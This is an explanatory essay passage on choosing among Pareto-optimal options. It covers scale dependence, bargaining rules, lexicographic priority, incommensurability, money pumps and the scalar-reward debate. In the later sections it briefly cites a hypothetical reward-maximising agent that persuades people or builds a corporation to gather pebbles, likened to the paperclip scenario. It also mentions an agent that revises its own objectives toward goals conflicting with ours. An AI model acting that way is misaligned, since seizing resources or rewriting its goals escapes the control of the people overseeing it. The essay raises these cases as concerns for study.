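The best pair is A and B in the first column, but B and C in the other two. A unit change multiplies every area by the same factor, so it can't alter the choice. Adding a constant to an objective has no effect if the designer also adds it to the reference point. A curved rescaling stretches some parts of the area more than others. Changing from p to trips makes a thin strip of area at a p of 0.99 grow 100 times as much as one at 0.90, so differences among very safe policies count far more on the trips scale.

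The same effect determines where a hypervolume-based algorithm places its points on a smooth front y = f(x).

1. Between two neighbouring points a small distance h apart on the x-axis, the rectangles miss a roughly triangular area of |f′|h²/2 below the front.
2. If there are δ points per unit of x, then h = 1/δ, and the missed area per unit of x is |f′|/(2δ).
3. With the best placement, one more point would reduce the missed area equally anywhere on the front. The reduction is |f′|/(2δ²), so δ must be proportional to √|f′|.

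For example, suppose the robot can run at any speed s from 1 to 10 deliveries per hour, with p = 1 − s/100. The slope is constant on the probability scale, so the points are evenly spaced. On the trip scale, the front is 100/s and its slope is 100/s², so the density of points is proportional to 1/s. Half the points then lie below 3.2 deliveries per hour, compared with about a quarter on the probability scale.

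He and colleagues use this dependence deliberately. They added their curved normalisation to SMS-EMOA, an algorithm that maximises hypervolume, and ran it on three test problems with differently shaped fronts. In each case, the algorithm's points moved to the part of the front that the chosen curve favoured.

### Distances, knees and tolerances

Another approach is to select the policy closest to the ideal point, which combines the best available value on each objective. For the robot this is (10, 0.99). The distance depends heavily on the unit of safety:

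| Safety measured as | Distance of A | Distance of B | Distance of C | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 0.09 | 4.00 | 8.00 | A |
| Collision-free trips per 100 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | B |
| Collision-free trips per 1,000 | 90.0 | 30.3 | 8.0 | C |

Neussel and Stein explain that changing an objective's units has the same effect as weighting it. Euclidean distance squares each shortfall, so measuring p as a percentage instead of a fraction multiplies the squared safety shortfall by 10,000.

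They also consider raising each shortfall to a power other than two. An exponent of 1 gives a weighted sum, and with very large exponents only the largest weighted shortfall matters. They prove that if a policy can be selected with positive weights under one exponent, it can also be selected with positive weights, possibly different ones, under any larger exponent, provided that distances are measured from a point slightly better than the ideal. For example, no weighted sum selects B on the scale of trips. With a weight of 1 on speed, squared shortfalls select B if the weight on trips is between 0.0065 and 0.0085, and the largest-shortfall rule selects B if that weight is between 0.044 and 0.107. A designer can therefore select B on either scale, but only by finding suitable weights.

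*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposes a rule that removes the effect of units by dividing each gain over the reference point by the largest available gain on that objective. The rule then selects the option whose smallest proportion is largest. With a reference of (0, 0.89), B achieves 60% of the largest gain in speed and 70% of the largest gain in safety, so its smallest proportion is 60%. The smallest proportion is 10% for A and 20% for C, so the rule selects B. If safety is measured on the scale of trips, B's smallest proportion falls to 17.5% and the rule selects C.

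This rule gives up Nash's second property, since removing an unchosen option can change the largest available gain. Kıbrıs reports that Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced that property with the requirement that a person must not end up worse off when new options become available without raising the best achievable value for anyone else.

Some designers look for a knee, a policy at which the front bulges outwards. One definition selects the policy furthest outside the straight line through the two ends of the front. For the robot, this is the policy with the highest weighted sum when the weights make A and C tie, so affine rescaling doesn't change the choice. B is the knee on the probability scale, but on the scale of trips it lies inside the line and the front has no knee. Definitions based on the angle of the bend are less robust, because even a change of units alters angles.

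Under additive ε-dominance, one policy dominates another if adding a tolerance ε to each of its values would make it at least as good on every objective. A designer could select the policy that needs the smallest ε to dominate all the others. The ε a policy needs is its largest shortfall from the ideal point, so this rule also selects A, B or C depending on whether the designer measures safety as a probability, per 100 trips or per 1,000. If each objective has its own ε, the designer can convert the tolerances after a unit change, but a curved rescaling causes the same difficulty as it does for a fixed slack.

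| Rule | Rescalings with no effect | Choice on probability scale | Choice on trips scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest product, reference (0, 0.89) | positive affine, with the reference converted | B | C |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, same reference | positive affine, with the reference converted | B | C |
| Closest to the ideal point | adding constants | A | C |
| Furthest outside the line from A to C | positive affine | B | none |
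| Smallest ε | adding constants | A | C |

### Rules that use only order

Could a better rule survive every separate rescaling and still select a compromise? Lloyd Shapley answered this for two-party bargaining in 1969. The result, restated for objectives, has four conditions:

- There are two objectives.
- The front is a continuous curve along which one objective falls as the other rises. It extends in both directions until one objective is down to its reference level.
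- The rule receives only the available value vectors and the reference point.
- If the designer applies a continuous, strictly increasing function to each objective, including the reference point, the rule returns the converted version of its earlier choice.

Safra and Samet explain in *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players* that the rule can then return only four points: the reference point, either end of the front, or the ideal point, which isn't available. So it can never return an available option that improves both objectives.

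The argument uses rescalings that map the front onto itself. Let the reference point be (0, 0) and the front be y = f(x) for 0 ≤ x ≤ X.

1. Choose a strictly increasing function φ that leaves 0 and X unchanged and raises every value between them.
2. Rescale y with ψ(y) = f(φ(f⁻¹(y))). Both f and f⁻¹ are decreasing and φ is increasing, so ψ is increasing.
3. The point (x, f(x)) moves to (φ(x), f(φ(x))), which is also on the front. The front as a whole is the same as before, but every point between its ends has moved.
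4. The rule receives the same front and the same reference point before and after the rescaling, so it must return the same vector. By the fourth condition, it must also return the vector to which its earlier choice has moved. Both are possible only if that choice did not move.

In the tariff negotiation, for example, suppose the country's payoff changes from t to √t and the Union's from 1 − t to 1 − √t. Each still ranks tariffs as before, and the possible pairs of payoffs are still those that add up to 1. A rule that selects equal payoffs chooses a tariff of 0.5 with the original payoffs but 0.25 with the new ones.

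The third condition excludes rules that contain their own constants, such as thresholds. A threshold of 0.95 on one of the robot's scales converts to 20 trips on the other, and it selects B on both. Without such a constant, an order-based rule cannot distinguish one interior point of a continuous front from another. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, thought this limitation reflected reality, because bargainers have to decide how badly they want something as well as what they want.

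#### Three objectives

With three objectives, an invariant compromise is possible. Safra and Samet describe Shapley's construction, now known as the Shapley–Shubik rule. It starts from the reference point (a₁, a₂, a₃) and finds the only point (x₁, x₂, x₃) for which

(a₁, x₂, x₃), (x₁, a₂, x₃) and (x₁, x₂, a₃)

are all on the front. The same step is then repeated from the new point, and the sequence converges to a point on the front.

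For example, if three people divide one unit of money and get nothing without an agreement, the first step gives 1/2 each. These shares total more than the money available, but any two of them add up to 1. The next steps give 1/4 each, then 3/8 each, and the sequence approaches 1/3 each. Each step depends only on which combinations lie on the front, and applying a strictly increasing function to someone's payoff doesn't change that. So the division stays equal even if one person's payoff is the square root of their share.

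The construction fails with two objectives. The first step goes from the reference point to the ideal point and the second goes back, so the sequence never converges.

*Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments* (Kıbrıs, 2004) proves that no rule with this full invariance can have all of Nash's other three properties. The Shapley–Shubik rule gives up the second of these, since removing options can change its choice unless the points used in the construction remain available. *Egalitarianism in ordinal bargaining* constructs infinitely many other invariant rules for three parties. Safra and Samet show that with more than three parties, the point required at each step still exists but may not be unique. They therefore take the lowest or highest value of each coordinate among the candidates, which also depends only on order.

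Vidal-Puga (2015), in *A non-cooperative approach to the ordinal Shapley-Shubik rule*, describes a negotiation in which three people make offers to one another in pairs. Under some assumptions about how they break ties, the outcome approaches the Shapley–Shubik point as the number of rounds grows.

### Ranks and sampled scores

Shapley's argument doesn't apply to the robot's original four policies. A strictly increasing function that maps a finite list of values onto itself must leave every value unchanged, so no rescaling can move one policy into another's place. According to Kıbrıs's 2008 survey, many invariant rules exist when there are finitely many options.

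One such rule ranks the policies in the Pareto set on each objective and selects the one whose worst rank is best. B is second on both speed and safety, while A and C are each third on one of them, so the rule selects B however the objectives are rescaled.

Now add two policies with value vectors (9.8, 0.901) and (9.6, 0.902). Both are nearly identical to A, and nothing dominates either of them.

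| Policy | Deliveries per hour | Probability p | Rank on speed | Rank on safety | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.90 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| First addition | 9.8 | 0.901 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Second addition | 9.6 | 0.902 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 0.96 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 0.99 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The second addition wins, and the chance of a collision on each trip rises from 4% to 9.8%, even though B and the designer's priorities haven't changed. An algorithm that happened to find more policies near A would have the same effect. Dominated policies can also matter if the designer ranks them. Including D would leave B's ranks unchanged but lower the second addition to fourth on safety, and the two would tie.

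Hönel and Löwe (2022), in *An Approach to Ordering Objectives and Pareto Efficient Solutions*, propose a version of ranking that doesn't depend on the policies already found. They sample decisions at random, calculate the objectives for each, and score an option on each objective by the share of the sample that does worse. These scores run from 0 to 1 and don't change under any strictly increasing rescaling of the objectives. The designer can then add or weight them.

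To test the method, they requested many trade-offs on a standard three-objective problem and measured, in scores, how far each result was from the request. The median error was 0.56 with weights on the raw objectives and 0.29 with weights on the scores. Training a small neural network to correct the weights in advance reduced the median error to 0.13. The test shows that weights on raw objectives are a poor way to request a particular balance of scores, although measuring errors in scores favours methods that aim at scores.

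The scores depend on how the designer samples decisions. Suppose the robot's top speed, from 1 to 3 metres per second, determines its policy, and a higher top speed means more deliveries but less safety. If the designer samples top speeds uniformly, a top speed of 2 scores 0.5 on both objectives, and every other top speed scores below 0.5 on one of them. Braking distance increases with the square of speed, so if the designer samples braking distances uniformly instead, the top speed that scores 0.5 on both is about 2.24. The designer therefore still has to choose a scale, but for the robot's settings instead of the objectives.

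### Choosing with a person's help

The designer can also show the front to a person and let them choose. If there are only three policies, the person can compare them directly. With a continuous front, someone has to decide which policies to show. For the front p = 1 − s/100, here are two lists of five policies, each evenly spaced on one scale of safety:

| Evenly spaced in | Probabilities p | Deliveries per hour |
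|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.90, 0.923, 0.945, 0.968, 0.99 | 10, 7.8, 5.5, 3.3, 1 |
| Mean trips to a collision | 0.90, 0.969, 0.982, 0.987, 0.99 | 10, 3.1, 1.8, 1.3, 1 |

A person who wants about six deliveries per hour will find a close match only in the first list.

The car buyer described by He and colleagues faces the same problem. In a list of ten cars evenly spaced in price from $40,000 to $400,000, four cost $170,000 or less, compared with seven in a list that follows the market. They argue the second list is more useful to most people. Their experiments test how well algorithms produce such lists, not how buyers respond to them.

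The scale can also mislead a person about the size of an improvement. Hönel and Löwe warn against assuming that equal steps on a scaled objective are equally good. In their test problem, lowering one objective from 60 to 50 raises its score by 0.037, while lowering the objective from 30 to 20 raises the score by 0.269. But these increases measure how many random decisions the improvement surpasses, and a result isn't necessarily more valuable because it is rarer.

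In interactive methods, a person answers questions during the search, and the answers guide where to search next. He et al. describe methods in which the person names a desired level for each objective, compares pairs of solutions, or states how much of one objective they would trade for another.

A desired level converts to a new scale just as a threshold does, but the algorithm then favours candidates close to that level, and closeness depends on the scale.

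A person can compare whole policies without a scale. If their preferences are consistent, a knockout among n policies finds their favourite in n − 1 comparisons. A program needs a scale when it uses the answers to predict preferences among policies that the person hasn't seen. Suppose the person prefers B to both A and C. A weighted sum can fit both answers on the probability scale, but not on the scale of trips.

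The same difficulty arises with trade-off questions. Suppose the person would give up one delivery per hour to raise p from 0.96 to 0.97, which raises the mean number of trips from 25 to 33.3. If the program uses a constant exchange rate between deliveries and p, it predicts that the person would give up one delivery to go from 0.98 to 0.99. If it uses a constant rate between deliveries and the mean number of trips, it predicts six deliveries, because the mean rises by 50 trips instead of 8.3. The designer can check which prediction is closer by asking the person again at 0.98.

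## Do these specifications avoid comparing the objectives?

A designer who picks B from the Pareto set states no weights, but the choice is consistent with only some weights. In a weighted sum of speed and p, B scores highest only if one percentage point of safety is worth between 0.67 and 1.33 deliveries per hour. This holds whether the designer chose B by using a threshold, slack or a selection rule, or by looking at the table. A critic can conclude that keeping the objectives separate only postpones or hides the comparison between them.

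### Priority as an extreme exchange rate

A weighted sum can reproduce even a priority order's ranking of the robot's four policies, although a priority order contains no exchange rate. It gives the safety-first ranking, C, B, D, A, whenever the safety weight is more than 133.3 times the speed weight, and the speed-first ranking, A, B, D, C, whenever the safety weight is less than 60 times the speed weight.

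For any finite list of policies, a weighted sum reproduces the priority order if the weight on the first objective is large enough. Let g be the smallest nonzero difference between two policies on the first objective, and R the largest difference on the second. If the first objective has a weight above R/g and the second has a weight of 1, the smallest gain on the first outweighs the largest loss on the second. For example, if a program stores p to six decimal places and speeds differ by at most 8 deliveries per hour, any safety weight above 8 million is enough. The critic can therefore describe the priority order as a very steep exchange rate that the designer hasn't stated.

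This description fails if p can take every value in an interval. For any weight w, a change that raises p by 1/(2w) and lowers speed by one delivery per hour reduces the weighted sum by 1/2, but it is an improvement under the priority order. Debreu (1954), in *Representation of a preference ordering by a numerical function*, proved the stronger result that no real-valued function can represent a lexicographic order on such a continuum. To see why, suppose a function u scored every combination of a p from 0.90 to 0.99 and a speed from 2 to 10, with higher scores for higher-ranked combinations.

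1. For each p, a speed of 10 scores higher than a speed of 2. The scores u(p, 2) and u(p, 10) are therefore the ends of an interval.
2. If p′ is greater than p, even (p′, 2) ranks above (p, 10). The interval for p′ lies entirely above the interval for p, so no two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains a fraction of two whole numbers, and each p has a different one because the intervals don't overlap.
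4. An infinite list can include every such fraction, but no list can include every p between 0.90 and 0.99. There are too few fractions, so u can't exist.

A list of scores can represent some preferences that a single score can't. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives a representation of preferences over gambles in which each gamble has several expected utilities, compared in order of priority.

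A strict priority order still compares the objectives, even though it is not an exchange rate. The philosopher James Griffin calls it "trumping" when any amount of one value, however small, is worth more than any amount of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* points out that trumping is compatible with measuring both values exactly. Thresholds resemble what Griffin calls "discontinuity", where, once there is enough of one value, any amount of a second outranks any further amount of the first.

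### What a choice reveals

How precisely the critic can infer an exchange rate from a choice also depends on which policies were available. If A had been unavailable, choosing B would show only that a percentage point is worth less than 1.33 deliveries per hour. The rate may also differ elsewhere on the scale. Suppose the designer later accepts an upgrade that raises p from 0.990 to 0.999 but loses two deliveries per hour. They have then given up about 2.2 deliveries per hour for each percentage point, well above the earlier interval. The designer need not have changed their mind, because they may care about the mean number of trips to a collision, which the upgrade raises from 100 to 1,000.

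No constant rate of exchange between the objectives would lead to an unsupported choice. When the designer measures safety in trips, no weights select B, although the robot and the choice are the same. The designer ranked B above A and above C, whichever scale is used. In each of these judgments, the designer weighs a loss on one objective against a gain on the other without setting a rate per unit. The critic is right that a deliberate choice of B compares the objectives, but that choice doesn't commit the designer to a rate, as the critic assumes it does.

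Some choices express no judgment. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes someone who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona. This person may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference only after further thought, and an observer sees the same behaviour in all three cases.

### Options that may not be comparable

A designer could also reply that some options have no ranking to discover. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, notes that philosophers have used "incommensurable" for various loosely related ideas. Engineers often apply the word to objectives. *Ethics2vec* (2025), for example, calls criteria incommensurable because they have different units. The philosophical debate instead concerns options, which are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good.

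Wang shows why having different units doesn't make objectives incomparable. A shopper may be exactly indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. A choice can also be easy when neither option dominates the other. A policy that makes one delivery a year with a p of 0.9901 belongs in the robot's Pareto set, but few people would hesitate to prefer B.

Joseph Raz's example is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, but they don't seem equally good either, because a slightly improved legal career would not then be clearly better than the musical one. Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. Applied to the robot, it runs as follows:

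1. Neither B nor C is better than the other.
2. A version of B with 6.1 deliveries per hour is better than B.
3. The improved version is still not better than C.
4. If B and C were equally good, the improved version would have to be better than C. They are therefore not equally good.

Raz concludes that such options are incomparable, and that reason permits choosing either. He also thinks that certain relationships partly consist in refusing some comparisons. Someone offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month typically feels indignant, and according to Raz, a person who would weigh companionship against money isn't capable of companionship. A priority order ranking companionship above money would misrepresent this view. Raz denies that companionship is worth more than money, because if it were, everyone who chose the money would be acting against reason.

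Chang accepts that neither option is better and that they aren't equal, but thinks they can still be comparable by being "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. To argue that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, she imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo. Each is slightly less creative than the one before, and the last is clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang argues that one small difference of a single kind can't make comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable with". A similar argument would show that a single grain is a heap, since removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

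Other philosophers explain the original examples by vagueness. "Better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, so that one of the three standard relations holds but it is indeterminate which. John Broome argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. His argument relies on a disputed principle about comparatives. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* questions the argument and presents a model that contains both vagueness and incommensurability. Others think that one option is better, or that they are equal, and we don't know which. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argued in 2023 that incommensurability conflicts with how comparative words work.

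| Explanation | Relation between B and C | What the designer may choose |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability (Raz) | no positive relation | either |
| Parity (Chang) | on a par | either |
| Vagueness (Broome) | indeterminate which standard relation holds | may itself be indeterminate |
| Ignorance | better, worse or equal, but unknown | the better one, if the designer can find out which it is |

The small-improvement argument doesn't show which of these explanations is right. A designer who didn't know which of B and C was better would also hesitate after a gain of 0.1 deliveries per hour. If the designer is only ignorant, better information may settle the choice, but on Raz's view even complete information would not.

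A designer can still act when the objectives are incommensurable. Amartya Sen holds that a choice is justified if no available option is better, even if the chosen one isn't best. If the designer has no grounds for ranking A, B and C, this standard permits any of them. A designer who picks one at random for that reason avoids comparing the objectives.

A designer can also allow some comparisons without fixing one rate. Wang suggests building an agent from several scoring rules with slightly different weights, which treats one option as better only if it scores higher under every rule. Suppose a percentage point of safety is worth between 0.8 and 1.6 deliveries per hour, depending on the rule. B then scores higher than A under every rule, but whether it scores higher than C depends on the rule. That is still true if B's speed rises to 6.1, so the agent passes the small-improvement test. At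 any speed above 6.8, B scores higher than C under every rule. Pareto dominance is the limiting case in which the rules include every combination of positive weights. Wang offers the idea as a sketch and doesn't test it. The designer would still have to decide which weights are reasonable.

### Swapping policies one at a time

Leaving pairs unranked can lead to a worse policy over a series of choices. Suppose the robot currently uses B, and its software may switch to any policy that the current one doesn't dominate. It may swap B for C, which is safer, and then C for D, which is faster. But B is both faster and safer than D. If someone charges a fee to switch from D back to B, the robot can repeat the cycle and pay each time, a scheme philosophers call a money pump.

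*Money-Pump Arguments* begins with the simpler case of a coffee drinker whose preferences form a cycle. Slack can produce a similar cycle when a designer compares policies in pairs. Pareto dominance contains no cycles, so a money-pump argument against it has to rely on the pairs of policies it leaves unranked.

The software could instead accept a swap only if the new policy dominates the current one. This prevents the loss, but the robot can then miss a better policy. Suppose it starts with D and can reach B only by first switching to C. Since C doesn't dominate D, the robot keeps D and never gets B. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell conclude from such problems that incomplete preferences lead an agent to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one with a worse result than another available plan. Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem rules out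 incomplete preferences. He replies to Wentworth and Lorell that they consider only one rule, under which the agent looks no further than the current offer.

Thornley proposes instead that the robot never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down, so a robot that has given up B for C must then refuse D. To solve the second problem as well, the robot has to look ahead and reject any series of swaps if another available series ends in a policy that dominates the result. Starting from D, it would accept C in order to reach B. The 2023 article *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems meant to show that agents with incomplete preferences don't have to follow dominated strategies. The question matters for Thornley's proposal for AI systems that let people shut them down, which relies on gaps in those systems' preferences.

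The remedy has costs:

- **Memory.** The robot has to remember every policy it has turned down. Two identical robots, both using C, may respond differently to an offer of D because only one of them used to have B.
- **Foresight.** The robot has to know which offers may follow. This cost isn't unique to incomplete preferences, since *Money-Pump Arguments* also assumes foresight when it argues that agents who maximise expected utility avoid exploitation over infinitely many offers.
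- **Lost freedom.** After giving up B, the robot acts as if C were better than D, although it originally had no preference between them. The order of the offers has settled the comparison. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that planning ahead only moves this narrowing of options, known as trammelling, to the very beginning.

The narrowing is only partial, because the robot can still move freely among A, B and C as long as switching carries no penalty. A weighted sum with positive weights avoids the problem without memory, because D always scores less than B, but the designer must state the rate at which one objective trades off against the other.

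Some philosophers see less of a problem for people. Broome thinks that someone who chooses law over music has also rejected every worse musical career, and can accept one later only by repudiating the earlier choice. Doing so may leave the person worse off but isn't irrational. Chang argues that when two options are on a par, a person can create a new reason to stay with one of them by committing to it.

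### The dispute over scalar reward

In AI research, the same disagreement is about whether one number is enough to specify what a system should do. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, argued that ethical, legal and safety frameworks for AI all require decisions to account for several factors that may conflict. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities arise from maximising reward, which they define as a single number at each step. They wrote that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as attitudes to risk and trade-offs over time.

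Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted combinations can't select policies on concave parts of the Pareto front, and that no single number can represent a lexicographic order. An agent with separate rewards can also learn about several trade-offs at once, so it can adapt quickly if its users' priorities change. Silver and colleagues regarded a single cumulative reward as the general problem and multi-objective methods as solutions for special cases. Vamplew and colleagues instead regarded the single reward as the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry.

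The two papers partly address different questions. Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis from the claim that rewards can express every goal. They expect similar abilities to arise from many different rewards. For example, a squirrel needs perception and memory whether it minimises hunger or pain. Even if they are right, their hypothesis leaves open which trade-offs a designer should want a system to make, and Vamplew and colleagues object to this gap. In one of Silver and colleagues' examples, an agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects might learn to persuade people or build a corporation to get more pebbles. Vamplew and colleagues compare this example to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system enslaves humanity to make paperclips.

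The critics' technical case is strongest for trained agents because, by Skalse and Abate's theorem, no ordinary reward function can express a priority order except in degenerate cases. But using separate rewards doesn't remove the comparison between objectives. In the procedure that Vamplew and colleagues recommend, the system learns a set of policies that are optimal for different utility functions, then selects the one that best fits its own utility function, which compares the objectives. An overseer then reviews the results. The advantage of separate rewards is that people can see the trade-off and change it, often without retraining the system.

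More recent papers question whether a correct trade-off exists. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. It argues that if Berlin is right, no consistent utility function can completely represent human values, and there are no correct weights to find. The argument depends on Berlin's view, since someone who thinks the comparison exists but is unknown can still hope to learn the right weights.

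Wang similarly argues that an agent designed to maximise one score can't recognise incommensurable options, because a single score presupposes that every pair of options can be ranked. Wang cites *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) for this point. The Pareto set doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't distinguish incommensurable options from equally good ones, or from pairs in which one option is clearly preferable.

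Training data can hide the difficulty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers usually make people choose the better of two answers, without letting them say that the answers aren't comparable. These forced choices can make a fully rational person look inconsistent. The paper calls for letting people state incomparability and for giving the assistant a list of payoffs instead of one. Wang doubts that adding this option for people would be enough, because most wouldn't reliably distinguish incomparability from indifference or uncertainty. Using trained experts instead would make the data less representative.

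*Ethics2vec* tries to infer an automated agent's ethical values from its behaviour. An auditor could use such a method to find trade-offs that nobody wrote down. But observed behaviour often fits a range of trade-off rates, as the choice of B does, and doesn't show whether anyone intended them.

### Who should compare, and when

In self-driving cars, engineers usually decide how to weigh the objectives against each other. According to Wang, the planning software scores each possible path by a weighted sum of objectives such as safety, comfort and progress, and engineers adjust the weights until the car performs well in test scenarios. Nobody claims that these weights are a defensible judgment about how to distribute risk. Vamplew and colleagues object that engineers are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers, and may not be responsible for the system once it is in use. They want the system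 to explain the available trade-offs to the people who are responsible for it.

Wang describes a case that comes closer to this ideal. Bertsimas and others used historical US data to simulate hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers. One policy ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for their distance from the donor hospital. The researchers recorded deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances for each policy, eliminated the dominated policies, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once policymakers choose a policy, it ranks patients automatically whenever an organ arrives. They compare the objectives once, in public and with the consequences for whole populations in view, so no one has to repeat the comparison for each patient.

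No one can foresee every trade-off. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot flying into an automated factory whose software has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damaged products and lost production. An agent that recognises its uncertainty could ask a person or shut down safely. If there is no time for either, it has to act, and people can review the decision afterwards. Wang makes the same point about driving, where handing every hard choice to the driver would be dangerous.

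When no one is available, the agent could pick at random. This is quick and may be fair. It seems appropriate for a choice between two holidays, but less so for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang adds that choosing at random partly releases an agent from accountability for the result.

The agent's remaining option is to settle the comparison by revising its own objectives, as people sometimes do when they deliberate. Wang knows of no current technology that can do this as people do, and warns that an agent able to change its objectives might adopt goals that conflict with ours. Even if developers could prevent that, people might want to make some of these decisions themselves.
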